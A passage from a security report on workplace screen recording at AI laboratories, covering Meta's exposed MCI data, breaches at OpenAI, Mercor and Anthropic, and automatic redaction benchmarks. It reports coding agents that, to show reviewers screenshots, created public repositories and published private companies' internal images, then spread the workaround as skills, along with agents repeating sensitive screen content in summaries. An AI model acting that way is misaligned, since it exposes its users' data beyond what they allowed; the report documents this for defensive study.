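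A company could hold the last hour of each recording on the employee's laptop and let her delete parts before the upload. She would not have to predict when a secret would appear, but she would still have to notice it. If the company excluded whole apps or teams from recording, she would have even less to do. Meta partly did this with its list of approved apps, but the list included email and chat, where almost anything can appear.

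None of these controls would suit a recorder meant to protect model weights, at least if employees could use them on their own, because someone planning to steal a checkpoint would pause the recording first or delete the relevant hour afterwards. A laboratory therefore can't give its most trusted staff the protection that Meta gave its office workers, and has to rely more on how it stores the recordings.

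### The exposure in June

The first sign of trouble came on Thursday 18 June. According to a timeline from Kasriel in Outlook Business, engineers applied a fix within four hours, but the data remained accessible. On Monday 22 June, a Meta engineer warned in an internal security notice that MCI data was still open to everyone in the company. *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta then had to restrict access further.

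Meta graded the incident SEV 2, the third most serious of six levels (Rollet and Dixit, 2026, *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes*). Paul and Singh of Reuters saw internal documents that listed full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, data about people and their performance, and sensitivity ratings from 1 to 4. If the ratings described the records stored with them, a curious colleague could have used them to find the most sensitive records.

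One employee wrote that thousands of staff had looked at tax and medical information on their work computers. According to Ticong, nobody has confirmed that the exposed records contained such details. The reports also don't mention passwords or research notes. But the exposed data included prompts, so it could have contained research ideas if the programme covered the researchers who build Meta's AI models.

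Meta announced on the Monday that it was pausing the programme while it investigated. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that the company had carefully designed MCI with privacy safeguards and had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed any data. The software was still recording that afternoon, and Meta said that switching it off for everyone would take time.

Bosworth was more critical in an internal post that day, which WIRED saw. He wrote that the programme's implementation had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review. He blamed "misconfigured ACLs" (access control lists, which specify who can open a file or table) and said Meta needed to track down every access to the data.

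The two statements are compatible, since Clayton was describing the design and Bosworth was describing how Meta had carried it out. But Bosworth's post makes Clayton's reassurance less convincing, because if Meta still had to track down every access, it had not finished checking whether anyone had misused the data. "Improperly" might also exclude access by an employee who came across the tables during ordinary work. Meta has not published the results of its check.

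The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard, and nobody has since reported a restart. Meta said it had not cancelled MCI permanently and suggested that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. Kasriel had said in June that Meta would restart MCI only when it was confident in its data protection, and that the company already had enough data to judge the tool's long-term value.

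### Whether all 45,000 tables held recordings

According to the security notice, the exposure affected "employee data across 45,000 hive tables". Hive, first developed at Facebook, is software for storing and searching very large amounts of data as tables. Companies use it to run a data warehouse, a central store of data that many teams analyze.

The 45,000 tables may not all have held data from MCI. "Employee data" could include records from other systems, and WIRED reports only that the tables included the kinds of activity on the list. SQ Magazine reports that Kasriel told employees that some data derived from MCI had become accessible to more people than intended, without giving a number. Ynet's *Meta’s AI employee surveillance backfires, exposing workers’ sensitive data* gives 45,000 as roughly the number of tables in Meta's database systems. The article is weak evidence because it also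 gets the severity grade wrong, but its different account shows how unclear the meaning of the figure is.

Bosworth later said that a researcher had put a transformed version of the data in the wrong place, which adds to the doubt. One person would be unlikely to create 45,000 tables by hand, though an automated job could. The figure in the notice may also include every table in the area where the permissions were wrong, even those without recordings.

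The exposed tables clearly included some MCI data, but the number of tables is a poor measure of how much. A single table could hold one day's clicks from one app or a year of messages from thousands of people.

### How restricted recordings became open to everyone

In the late June interview, Bosworth said that the data was "quite secure" and that only a handful of people could reach it. The researcher was working "downstream", with data that had already left the original store. Bosworth said that Meta did not suspect foul play and that there had been "no breach", apparently meaning no outside intrusion. His explanation fits his earlier remark about access lists if the new location had broader permissions than the original.

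In an invented example, an engineer pastes a storage key into a terminal, and the recorder saves it in a raw dataset that ten people can open. One of them wants to train an agent. Raw keystrokes are awkward to use, so she writes a program that matches each action with what was on the screen and saves the results as new tables in the data warehouse.

New tables made from the raw dataset do not necessarily keep its access restrictions. In many warehouses, a new table takes its permissions from the folder or database where its creator puts it. If every engineer can read that folder or database, every engineer can now read the key. Checking the original dataset's permissions would not reveal the problem, because they have not changed.

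Combining the data with other records can make it more sensitive. The researcher might add job titles to compare how engineers and managers work, or chat transcripts to show what an employee was trying to do. It is unclear from the reports whether the performance data on Meta's list came from a combination like this or from recordings of managers writing reviews.

According to the question-and-answer document that Paul and Sterling describe, Meta had planned to separate the recordings from information that identified employees, and would then be unable to look up or delete one person's data. But removing names does little to conceal identities if the text contains a private conversation, because people mention each other by name and discuss things that colleagues will recognise. The separation could also have made it hard for Meta to tell an employee which of her messages others had been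 able to read.

Meta has not explained why its first fix failed. Restricting access to one table leaves any copies open, and a program that rebuilds tables every night can restore the old permissions each time. After any such fix, someone should try to open the data from an ordinary account, and try again the next day.

A company can reduce the risk by making each new table inherit the strictest permissions of the data used to build it. This would annoy researchers, because even a harmless count of clicks per app would stay locked until someone approved its release, but the delay is worth it for recordings of employees' screens. A simpler method is to have researchers work in a separate workspace where they can't save anything to the general warehouse. Encryption would also help if ordinary warehouse users could not get the keys.

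### Using security recordings as training data

An AI laboratory may be tempted to use its security recordings to train agents, as Meta used MCI. To learn to do AI research, agents need examples of people doing it, and recordings of the laboratory's own researchers would be unusually good examples. The employee who analysed MCI's logs thought Meta's data could support "a complete behavioral model" of how someone does their job.

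Investigators open a security recording only when they suspect something, so it can stay locked up for months. But researchers have to inspect training data, remove bad examples and try several versions, and each version is another copy to protect. Removing all the sensitive content may also make the data less useful, because a model can't learn which menu item to choose without seeing what the person was working on.

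A model trained on the recordings could also leak secrets. Language models sometimes memorise unusual strings from their training data and repeat them when prompted, so a key or an unpublished idea could appear in an answer. Deleting the original recording would not remove the secret from the model. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the MCI data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this risk applies.

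Reuse can also create legal problems. European data-protection law restricts the use of personal data for purposes incompatible with the one for which it was collected. Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the privacy group NOYB, told Paul and Sterling that feeding an employee's work chats into an AI model is incompatible with the original purpose. Meta told its Irish regulator that neither European employees' data nor screen content was part of the tool's "primary purpose". A laboratory that tells staff it records them for security, then trains a model on the recordings, could face a similar objection.

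The safest policy is to keep security recordings out of training. If a laboratory wants examples of research work, it can ask volunteers to record chosen tasks on machines that have no access to weights or working keys. The examples would be fewer and a little artificial, but the laboratory may not lose much if Bosworth is right that variety matters more than volume.

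## Research methods exposed through message stores and contractors

In 2023, a hacker took research ideas from OpenAI's internal forum. In 2026, hackers claimed to have stolen from Mercor, a company that supplies AI laboratories with training data, and security researchers gained access to employees' messages at Anthropic. Nobody has reported finding research ideas in the staff recordings that Meta exposed.

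Much of this material was conversation, such as chat messages and meeting transcripts. None of it is known to have come from a recorder that a laboratory built to monitor access to its weights. The closest thing to such a recorder is software that allegedly took screenshots of Mercor contractors' screens.

### How three sentences can save a competitor 75 days

In an invented example, a laboratory wants its next model to be better at mathematics and suspects that more computer code in the training data would help, but it doesn't know how much code to add, or when. It tests every combination of five proportions of code, four points in the run at which to add it, and two schedules for the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Each of the 40 tests takes six days on a small model, and the laboratory can run four at once, so the tests take 60 days.

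Results from small models can be misleading, so the laboratory then trains two larger ones, one after the other, for three weeks each. On day 102, a researcher posts the result in the team's chat: "Code at 30%, only for the last fifth of the run. Earlier than that hurts reading. Holds at the larger size."

A rival who reads this message can check the recipe on one small model and one larger one in 27 days. That saves 75 days and the compute for 39 small runs and one large run.

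A colleague replies that machine-written proofs helped the small models but made the larger ones worse, so the team has dropped them. Laboratories rarely publish failures like this. A rival with the same idea that had not read this message would see good results from its small models and probably pay for a large run.

The 64 weights from the invented session take up about five times as much text as the message about code but would not save the rival even a day.

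In real chats, a thief has to find the useful message among thousands of others, including guesses that later turned out to be wrong. A result may also depend on data that only the original laboratory has. But a rival with enough computing power can test a leaked idea for much less than it would cost to discover it.

### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's forum

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024 in an article that The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI. The article does not identify the stolen designs, so outsiders cannot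 judge their value.

OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack at a company meeting in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also thought that the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to another country's government, so they saw no threat to national security and did not inform the FBI.

A company that judges a theft by whether it involved customers' data will treat a theft from a research forum as minor. The belief that the hacker was a private individual was not very reassuring either, since a private individual can sell or publish stolen ideas.

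Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical programme manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the intrusion, arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 for leaking other information, and called the dismissal politically motivated. An OpenAI spokesperson said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

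Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that if someone else owned the company's latest technology, it would probably not be hugely harmful to society. She was referring to the dangers of models at that time. A competitor could still have gained a lot from stolen designs.

### What OpenAI's staff had warned about

Some employees had raised concerns about OpenAI's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a republished Reuters report. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and in Slack, a workplace chat service.

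OpenAI and one of the five people said that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI added that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the weights or other critical details of its models. This is more reassuring about the weights than about research ideas, because a method can also appear in an old Slack discussion that nobody thought to restrict.

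The shared repository was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. An internal search tool can help a dishonest employee in the same way. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool meant for staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. An employee could use a similar tool to find documents about a training method just as easily.

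Some of the staff who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. One person told Reuters that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

Open access does prevent some repeated work. In the invented example, the message about code would also save another team in the same laboratory 75 days. If only eight people can read it, a ninth may spend the summer repeating the tests. A laboratory has to decide which results are valuable enough to restrict even if some work is repeated, usually before it knows which results will matter.

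### What Mercor confirmed and what others allege

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers have included Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2026, Mercor was affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services.

The attack resembled the one on GitHub build logs a year earlier. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group called TeamPCP first tampered with a security scanner, which gave it the credentials of a LiteLLM maintainer. The group then published two malicious versions of the library, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. These versions collected API keys, cloud credentials and environment variables, where developers often keep keys, and sent them to the attackers' server. One version ran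 whenever any Python program started on the machine, even if it did not use LiteLLM.

Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). It said it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were examining it. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken Mercor's data. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the claims, and it was unclear how the gang had obtained the data.

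| Claim | Who made it | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor | Confirmed |
| Thieves took Slack data, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI | Lapsus$, which published samples | Samples appeared to show this |
| Thieves took about 4 terabytes | Lapsus$ | Disputed between news reports |
| This included 939 gigabytes of source code and about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents | Hackers and court filings | Alleged |
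| The breach exposed screenshots of contractors' computers | Lawsuits | Alleged |

The Next Web wrote on 4 April that Mercor itself had found about four terabytes of data exposed. Two days later, TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported that Mercor had not validated the hackers' figure or confirmed the full scope of the exposed data. TechRepublic's account is safer to rely on because The Next Web attributes its details about the four terabytes to hackers and court filings. If those details are right, interview videos and identity documents made up more than 70% of the data.

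Hausfeld, a law firm representing some of the people suing Mercor, describes its complaint of 21 April on a page called *Mercor Data Breach*. The complaint alleges that Mercor used Insightful, a monitoring product, to collect screenshots from contractors' personal devices, and stored them centrally with recorded interviews, facial data and tax information. The screenshots are the part of the case most like a laboratory's session recordings.

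Plaintiffs also allege that Mercor shared data from this monitoring with its clients, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. If it did, the clients may also hold copies of the recordings. The Jerusalem Post reports that Mercor denied wrongdoing.

### Why Meta paused its work with Mercor

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated the breach, according to WIRED, whose reporting TechRepublic and The Next Web summarise. Meta did not comment publicly, so its reasons come from press reports. The Next Web describes a fear that the thieves had learned how Meta and other customers choose their training data, have people label it, and train their models.

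An invented example shows why a supplier would know about a laboratory's research methods. A laboratory orders 3,000 worked tax problems from a contractor firm and includes a page of grading instructions. An answer loses marks if it cites a repealed law, and loses more if it sounds certain about a disputed point. Anyone who reads the order learns which skill the laboratory wants to improve, roughly how many examples it thinks it needs and what it considers a good answer. The contractor keeps the instructions open on her screen all afternoon, next to two answers from an unreleased model that she has to compare, so a single screenshot could capture both the instructions and the answers.

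A firm that serves several competing laboratories may store such orders from all of them, so one theft could expose all their plans.

Nobody has publicly shown that this happened at Mercor. Nolan described online reports about customers' datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed. OpenAI kept its projects with Mercor running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its own training data. Meta's pause is weak evidence about what the thieves took, because Meta might have paused the work until it knew more even if they had taken only contractors' personal details.

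By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions. According to PYMNTS, they allege that interview recordings, facial data and screenshots were exposed. The suits mainly concern harm to workers. Even if they succeed, they may never establish which training methods leaked, because a laboratory has little reason to describe its lost secrets in open court.

LiteLLM suffered a separate attack in October 2026, as Martin reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). In May, the project had accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to a tool it used for running AI agents. It removed the file but did not cancel the key. The attacker used the key to get an access token for LiteLLM's code, then released another version that stole credentials. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times. No account links this attack to Mercor,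 but it shows that removing a leaked file is not enough if the key in it still works.

### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

Cathedral is a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). In October 2026, it told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. The agents took less than 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), which draws on a Washington Post report. Some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

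The agents got in through flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for administrative and sales tasks. Cathedral reported the flaws to the software makers and did not name them publicly.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and basic user account records. It said they had not reached the code or weights of its AI systems, or customers' conversations with its models. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Anthropic also disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

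Cathedral called the test a wake-up call for every company in America, because weaknesses in ordinary business software had been enough to get in. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national-security implications. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws, by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

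Anthropic said the researchers had spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software before they turned to outside tools. Cathedral's 12-hour figure seems to leave out those days. Counting them makes the attack look slower but supports Cathedral's main point, since the researchers succeeded only when they tried software that Anthropic had not written.

Anthropic's statement about code and weights also doesn't settle whether research ideas were exposed. A Slack discussion of a new model contains neither, but it could include a message like the one about code in the invented example. The published accounts don't give the contents of the messages about the models.

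Both companies had reasons to shape the story. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government agencies and businesses, and Anthropic needs customers to trust it. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, gave the most useful outside opinion after reading Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems creates risks everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

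Officials in Washington were more alarmed than OpenAI's executives had been in 2023. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration worried that if a few young founders could do this, foreign competitors might soon be able to as well.

### Why no weights were reported stolen

In none of these cases did anyone report the theft of weights.

| Company | What others reached | Position on weights | How the public found out |
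|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Forum discussions of its technologies | The hacker did not reach the systems that house its AI, according to two people | Anonymous sources, more than a year later |
| Mercor, 2026 | Slack data and recordings, according to hackers and plaintiffs | No report that it held any | Mercor confirmed the attack, and hackers published samples |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Slack messages, meeting transcripts and business records | Anthropic said they were untouched | A newspaper saw Cathedral's draft report |

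The Mercor case doesn't show how well laboratories protect their weights, because a data supplier has little reason to hold them. The other two companies did have weights to steal. Anthropic said that Cathedral spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which is some evidence that the better-guarded systems withstood the attack. But Cathedral was working under a bug-bounty programme and said it had limited its access, whereas a spy would have kept going.

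Yildirim mentions a similar case from September 2026, in which friendly hackers proved that software flaws had exposed several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. Such accounts can contain saved conversations about work, but Yildirim does not report what was in these accounts.

It is reasonable to guess from these cases that attackers reach conversations more often than weights, since companies give many more people access to chat and connect it to more outside software. There are too few cases to show how much more often, or how common either kind of theft is. Nobody has published the number of attempts on each kind of store, and a company may never notice that an attacker has copied a forum, because the original stays in place.

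Companies can also keep quiet about the thefts they do notice. OpenAI's employees knew about the forum intrusion more than a year before the public did, and outsiders learned of it only because two people talked to a reporter. A laboratory whose model weights were stolen might be just as reluctant to disclose it.

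## Secrets in screenshots and the limits of automatic redaction

*PixelLeak*, a report by the security company Glow, found that by September 2026 AI coding agents had put more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations, including a frontier AI laboratory, in public GitHub repositories. The images were screenshots that developers had asked the agents to provide of their work, and no attacker was involved in exposing them.

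The images, including a few videos, are session recordings because they show what an agent did and saw. But the agents made them to get code changes approved, not to monitor anyone. Glow does not mention weights or describe what the AI laboratory's images showed.

### How an agent came to publish its screenshots

When developers change how a program looks, they add before-and-after screenshots to the pull request, the GitHub page where colleagues review the change before accepting it. In a browser, they can drag the images onto the page. Agents usually work through gh, GitHub's command-line program, which could send only text until September.

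If an agent saves the pictures in the private project and links to them, reviewers will see broken images, because GitHub fetches linked pictures without logging in. Glow's researchers saw an agent run into this problem in a test when they asked Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 5 model, to change the colour of a header in a Minesweeper game and show the result. The agent created a separate public repository, put two screenshots there and linked to them from the private pull request. A reviewer would see two ordinary pictures and have no reason to ask where they were stored.

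This was one task with one model. In its written reasoning, the agent also mentioned a rule that the private repository should contain only one file, which gave it another reason to put the pictures elsewhere. Still, Glow considers the reasoning representative of many of the real cases.

In one of those cases, a developer at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent published screenshots that included a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

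### The gitshot tool and a workaround that spread

About a third of the affected organisations had developers who used gitshot, a small free tool for adding screenshots to code reviews. According to its documentation (vipulgupta2048, *gitshot*), the tool creates a public repository under the user's account the first time it runs. It attaches the images to a "release", a feature meant for distributing finished software, so the repository's file list looks empty. If the user isn't logged in to gh, the tool sends the images to a free file-hosting site instead.

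The gitshot documentation warns people not to use the tool to upload credentials or internal dashboards. But gitshot also comes as a skill for agents, and at several large organisations the agent found the tool itself, so the developer may never have seen the warning.

*gh-image* (2026) kept images from private projects private by using the same upload route as GitHub's web page. According to gitshot's documentation, that route requires the cookies of a logged-in browser. This is not ideal either, because an agent using the route would presumably have to handle the same kind of session token that the thief took from Okta's customers.

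At a financial services firm, images published through gitshot showed the internal treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client. Two screen recordings showed a person or program working through the console used for moving money. The recordings reveal more than a screenshot would because they show the order of the steps and the input required at each one.

The most complete leak that Glow found was at a software vendor whose agents began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill and were using it on every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. A competitor could have learned about these features from the summaries alone.

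### GitHub's fix and the images left behind

In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a security team that checks only the company's GitHub account would miss them. Wiz had found the same weakness with leaked keys.

On 1 September 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 2.99.0 of gh, which can attach images and videos directly to a pull request. Images attached to a private project this way should stay private, because GitHub has restricted access to such attachments since 2023. GitHub announced the feature as a convenience for people and agents, and did not mention exposed images. The release came eight days before Glow began notifying the affected organisations, so GitHub was not responding to Glow's published report.

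The new version removes the original reason for the workaround, but it does not delete images that were already published or change a skill that tells an agent to use a public repository. It also does not work with GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines. GitHub was still adjusting the feature in late October, when it changed how gh checks the tokens of installed apps, according to Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

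Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, recommends checking the personal accounts of everyone who has contributed to a company's private projects, including people who have left. He also advises companies to require a person's approval before an agent makes anything public, and to enforce this through the agent's permissions instead of its instructions. Requiring approval through permissions is the best of the proposed remedies because it would also stop future workarounds.

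### How far to trust Glow's count

Heaton notes that Glow sells software for controlling what agents can do, and that it has not published how it found or counted the images. He reports that The Hacker News, a security news site, did its own search and counted roughly 130 public repositories that gitshot had made. The site also checked the tool's code, which stores images publicly by default. These findings support Glow's explanation and its figure of more than 100 gitshot accounts, but not the total of 13,000 images.

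*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) notes that Glow did not name the organisations. Without names, nobody outside can ask the AI laboratory what it lost. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) gives the number of organisations as 343, compared with Glow's "over 300". Heaton's article, published three weeks after Glow's report, contains no reply from GitHub or any of the organisations.

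Nobody knows how many of the images contained a working key. Ordinary secret scanners could not have counted them or stopped the uploads, because they only scan text.

### Masking values the system already knows

The simplest redaction compares a recording with a list of known secrets and covers any exact match. GitHub Actions does this with the secrets a project has registered. Databricks, a data platform with notebooks, does it with values that code fetches from its secret store, so a cell that prints one displays a placeholder.

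Exact-match masking rarely covers the wrong thing, unless somebody registers a short, common word as a password. It also works for credentials with no recognisable format. In the invented session from the start of this report, it would have covered the storage key in the notebook and the server log if the key was on the list.

The method fails if the value changes before it reaches the recording, as happened in the tj-actions attack. This can also happen without an attacker, such as when a program splits a long value across two lines.

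Automatic redaction also misses secrets that aren't on its list. A colleague may paste in a key from another company, or a program may request a new token halfway through a job. To mask everything, a laboratory would need an up-to-date list of every working credential, and the machine that held the list would be an attractive target for thieves. Giving each recorder only the secrets used in its own session is safer, but it makes the list less complete.

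### Recognising secrets by their form or context

Pattern matching looks for text with a certain form, so it can find a secret that nobody has registered. Many companies start all their keys with their own fixed prefix, which makes the keys easy to recognise. Some numbers also contain a check. For example, a scanner can calculate the last digit of a payment card number from the others, which lets it reject about nine in ten random numbers of the right length.

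DataRobot's *PII Leakage* describes a test that uses patterns to find personal data in AI agents' answers. It covers email addresses, phone numbers, US social security numbers, card numbers and IP addresses. DataRobot considers patterns faster, cheaper and more reliable than a language model for these items, but warns that patterns miss names and postal addresses written in ordinary text. The word "Grant", for example, could be a person, a sum of money or a database command, and a scanner cannot determine which from its form.

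A trained model can use the surrounding words to determine what to redact, so it may detect a name in a window title or a password that follows "log in with". It will also make mistakes that are hard to predict. If it runs on another company's servers, the laboratory has to send its unredacted recordings there.

Before software can search a screenshot for secrets as text, it must convert the visible text into characters, a process called optical character recognition (OCR). VIDIZMO, which sells redaction software, describes OCR as part of the usual method for screen recordings. If OCR reads a zero in a secret as the letter O, a search for the exact string will miss it. A model can also search the image for sensitive areas without using OCR.

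### The ScreenLeak test

*ScreenLeak* (Beaumont, May 2026) tests how well existing tools find personal data, keys and company information on computer screens. Its three parts cover short pieces of screen text such as window titles, invented screenshots of programs such as Slack and Outlook, and records of AI agents at work. All the names and secrets are invented.

| Tool | Text with nothing missed | Screenshots with nothing missed | Clean screenshots wrongly marked |
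|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0% | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.7% | 3.2% | 22.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.8% | 2.1% | 35.5% |
| Beaumont's own detectors | 80.9% | 95.3% | 0% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 38.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Google Cloud DLP | 37.7% | 2.6% | 19.4% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 35.4% | 0.5% | 48.4% |
| Hand-written patterns | 33.9% | 2.6% | 3.2% |

The general models did much better on text than Google's and Microsoft's redaction products. According to Beaumont, this is because those products were made for documents such as CVs and support tickets, while screen text consists of fragments. The hand-written patterns did almost as well as the products.

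Beaumont gives the number of text samples as 422 in most places but 345 in one. The percentages fit 345, because GPT-5.5's 90.7% is 313 out of 345 and no whole number out of 422 rounds to 90.7%. The other 77 samples may contain nothing sensitive, as is the case for 31 of the 221 screenshots.

### What the screenshot scores measure

Beaumont's image detector found everything sensitive in 181 of the 190 screenshots that contained sensitive information (95.3%). Beaumont had trained the detector on screenshots from the same program that generated the test images. The test images were new to the detector, but they used the same page layouts and drew on the same lists of names, email addresses and secrets. Real screens may differ more from the training images, for example by showing a new program, a dark colour scheme or three overlapping windows.

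Beaumont acknowledges this, calling the score an upper bound and expecting a smaller lead on real screens. The other tools had no such training, so the detector had an advantage in the test where it beat Gemini by 91 points.

The scoring rule may also make the general models look worse than they would be in use. A tool's box around a secret counted as a match only if the area it shared with the correct box was at least 30% of the total area the two boxes covered together.

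Suppose a key fills a box 100 pixels wide and 20 high. A tool that blacks out the whole line, 400 pixels wide, hides the key completely but scores only 2,000 ÷ 8,000 = 0.25 and fails. A tool that draws a box of the right size 10 pixels too low scores 1,000 ÷ 3,000 = 0.33 and passes, even though the top half of the key is still visible. Beaumont found that the general models often put their boxes in roughly the right place, so a laboratory that covered whole lines might get better results from them, but the scores cannot be used to work out how much better.

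### Agents that repeat what they see

The last part of ScreenLeak used 25 records of agents at work. Beaumont put four sensitive items in the screen content of each record and then asked the agent for a brief summary or next step.

| Model | Tasks with nothing repeated | Average number of items repeated, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 1.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 1.28 |

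With only 25 tasks, the differences are uncertain. GPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 80%. Not every repetition is harmful, since the user may have wanted a summary that names a customer.

The models almost never repeated API keys, but they often repeated people's names, company names and references to internal code repositories. Beaumont thinks developers have trained the models hard to refuse to repeat strings that look like keys. An agent that summarises a research session may therefore leave out the storage key but include the name of the unreleased project. A laboratory that wants an agent to summarise its recordings should redact them first rather than rely on the agent to leave out sensitive information.

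### The author's interest and other tests

Beaumont works on Screenpipe, software that, according to its *Security Whitepaper* (2026), records a user's screen and sound and stores them on the user's device. Screenpipe offers redaction, so it benefits from a test in which a small, specialised detector beats the large companies' models, though Beaumont says that *ScreenLeak* is not a vendor's sales pitch. Beaumont has published the scoring code and a small sample of the test data, and researchers can request the rest.

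Screenpipe (2026) said in April that its text filter caught more than 99% of common kinds of personal data in its own tests. Beaumont's best text detector scored 80.9% a month later. The two figures may concern different models, and the lower one comes from a stricter measure, which counts a whole sample as a failure if a single item is missed. The gap is still a good reason to ask any vendor how it calculated its percentage. Screenpipe advises users not to rely on the filter alone for important secrets, and to avoid recording password managers.

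Academic researchers have built a larger test, *WebPII*, with 44,865 labelled images of online shops. The images are also synthetic, and a shop's checkout page has little in common with a terminal full of training logs. However, *WebPII* does cover data in forms that someone is still filling in, a problem that matters for video.

Newer models may do better than those Beaumont tested. Glow's September experiment used a later Claude model, and Screenpipe now offers a newer version of its image detector, though it warns that the detector may miss items on unusual or low-quality screens. A laboratory should test any of these tools on its own screens, with fake keys planted in them, before relying on a published score.

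### A secret shown in thirty frames

A video gives a detector many chances to fail. Suppose a detector misses a key in 4.7% of frames, the failure rate from Beaumont's screenshot test, and the key is visible in 30 frames. If each miss were independent of the others, the chance that the detector would cover the key in every frame is 0.953 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 24%. The key would escape at least once with a probability of

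1 − 0.953³⁰ ≈ 0.76, or 76%.

One clear frame is enough to copy a forty-character key. The key in the invented session was on screen for five minutes, or 300 frames at one frame per second. Automatic redaction would almost certainly miss it in at least one of those frames, and would miss it in 14 on average.

Real misses are correlated. If the researcher leaves her screen unchanged for half a minute, the detector processes nearly the same picture 30 times and will probably give the same result each time. If the frames were identical, the chance of any miss would fall to 4.7%, but a miss would leave the key visible for the full half minute. Most real videos fall between independent misses and identical frames, because people scroll, move windows and open menus, and video compression slightly changes the picture from frame to frame.

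| Assumption | Chance that the key is visible at least once | The same chance with perfect tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame is independent | 76% | Almost zero |
| All 30 frames are identical | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Tracking means following the same area of the screen from one frame to the next. If the detector finds the key in frame 12, the software can cover the same text in frames 1 to 11 and 13 to 30, even where the detector missed it. If misses were independent, the detector would have to miss the key in all 30 frames for it to stay visible. A laboratory should worry about keys that the detector never recognises in any frame, perhaps because the font or program is unfamiliar, since tracking cannot help with those.

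Tracking backwards is especially useful when someone types a key by hand. The first 20 characters may match no pattern, so the detector recognises the key only once it is complete, and earlier frames have already shown most of it. The software can cover those frames only if it has not yet sent them to storage. A recorder that saves each frame immediately would need to add a short delay and hold the unredacted frames somewhere in the meantime.

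A laboratory that also records text could use that text to clean the video. The server log in the invented session contains the key at 10:07, when the researcher printed it. Once a scanner finds the key, the software can black out the whole notebook window from 10:07 until the text disappears at 10:12. This method loses five minutes of video but does not depend on reading tiny letters correctly. It would not help with a key that appeared only on screen, such as one in a colleague's message.

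### Why weights and ideas escape the scanner

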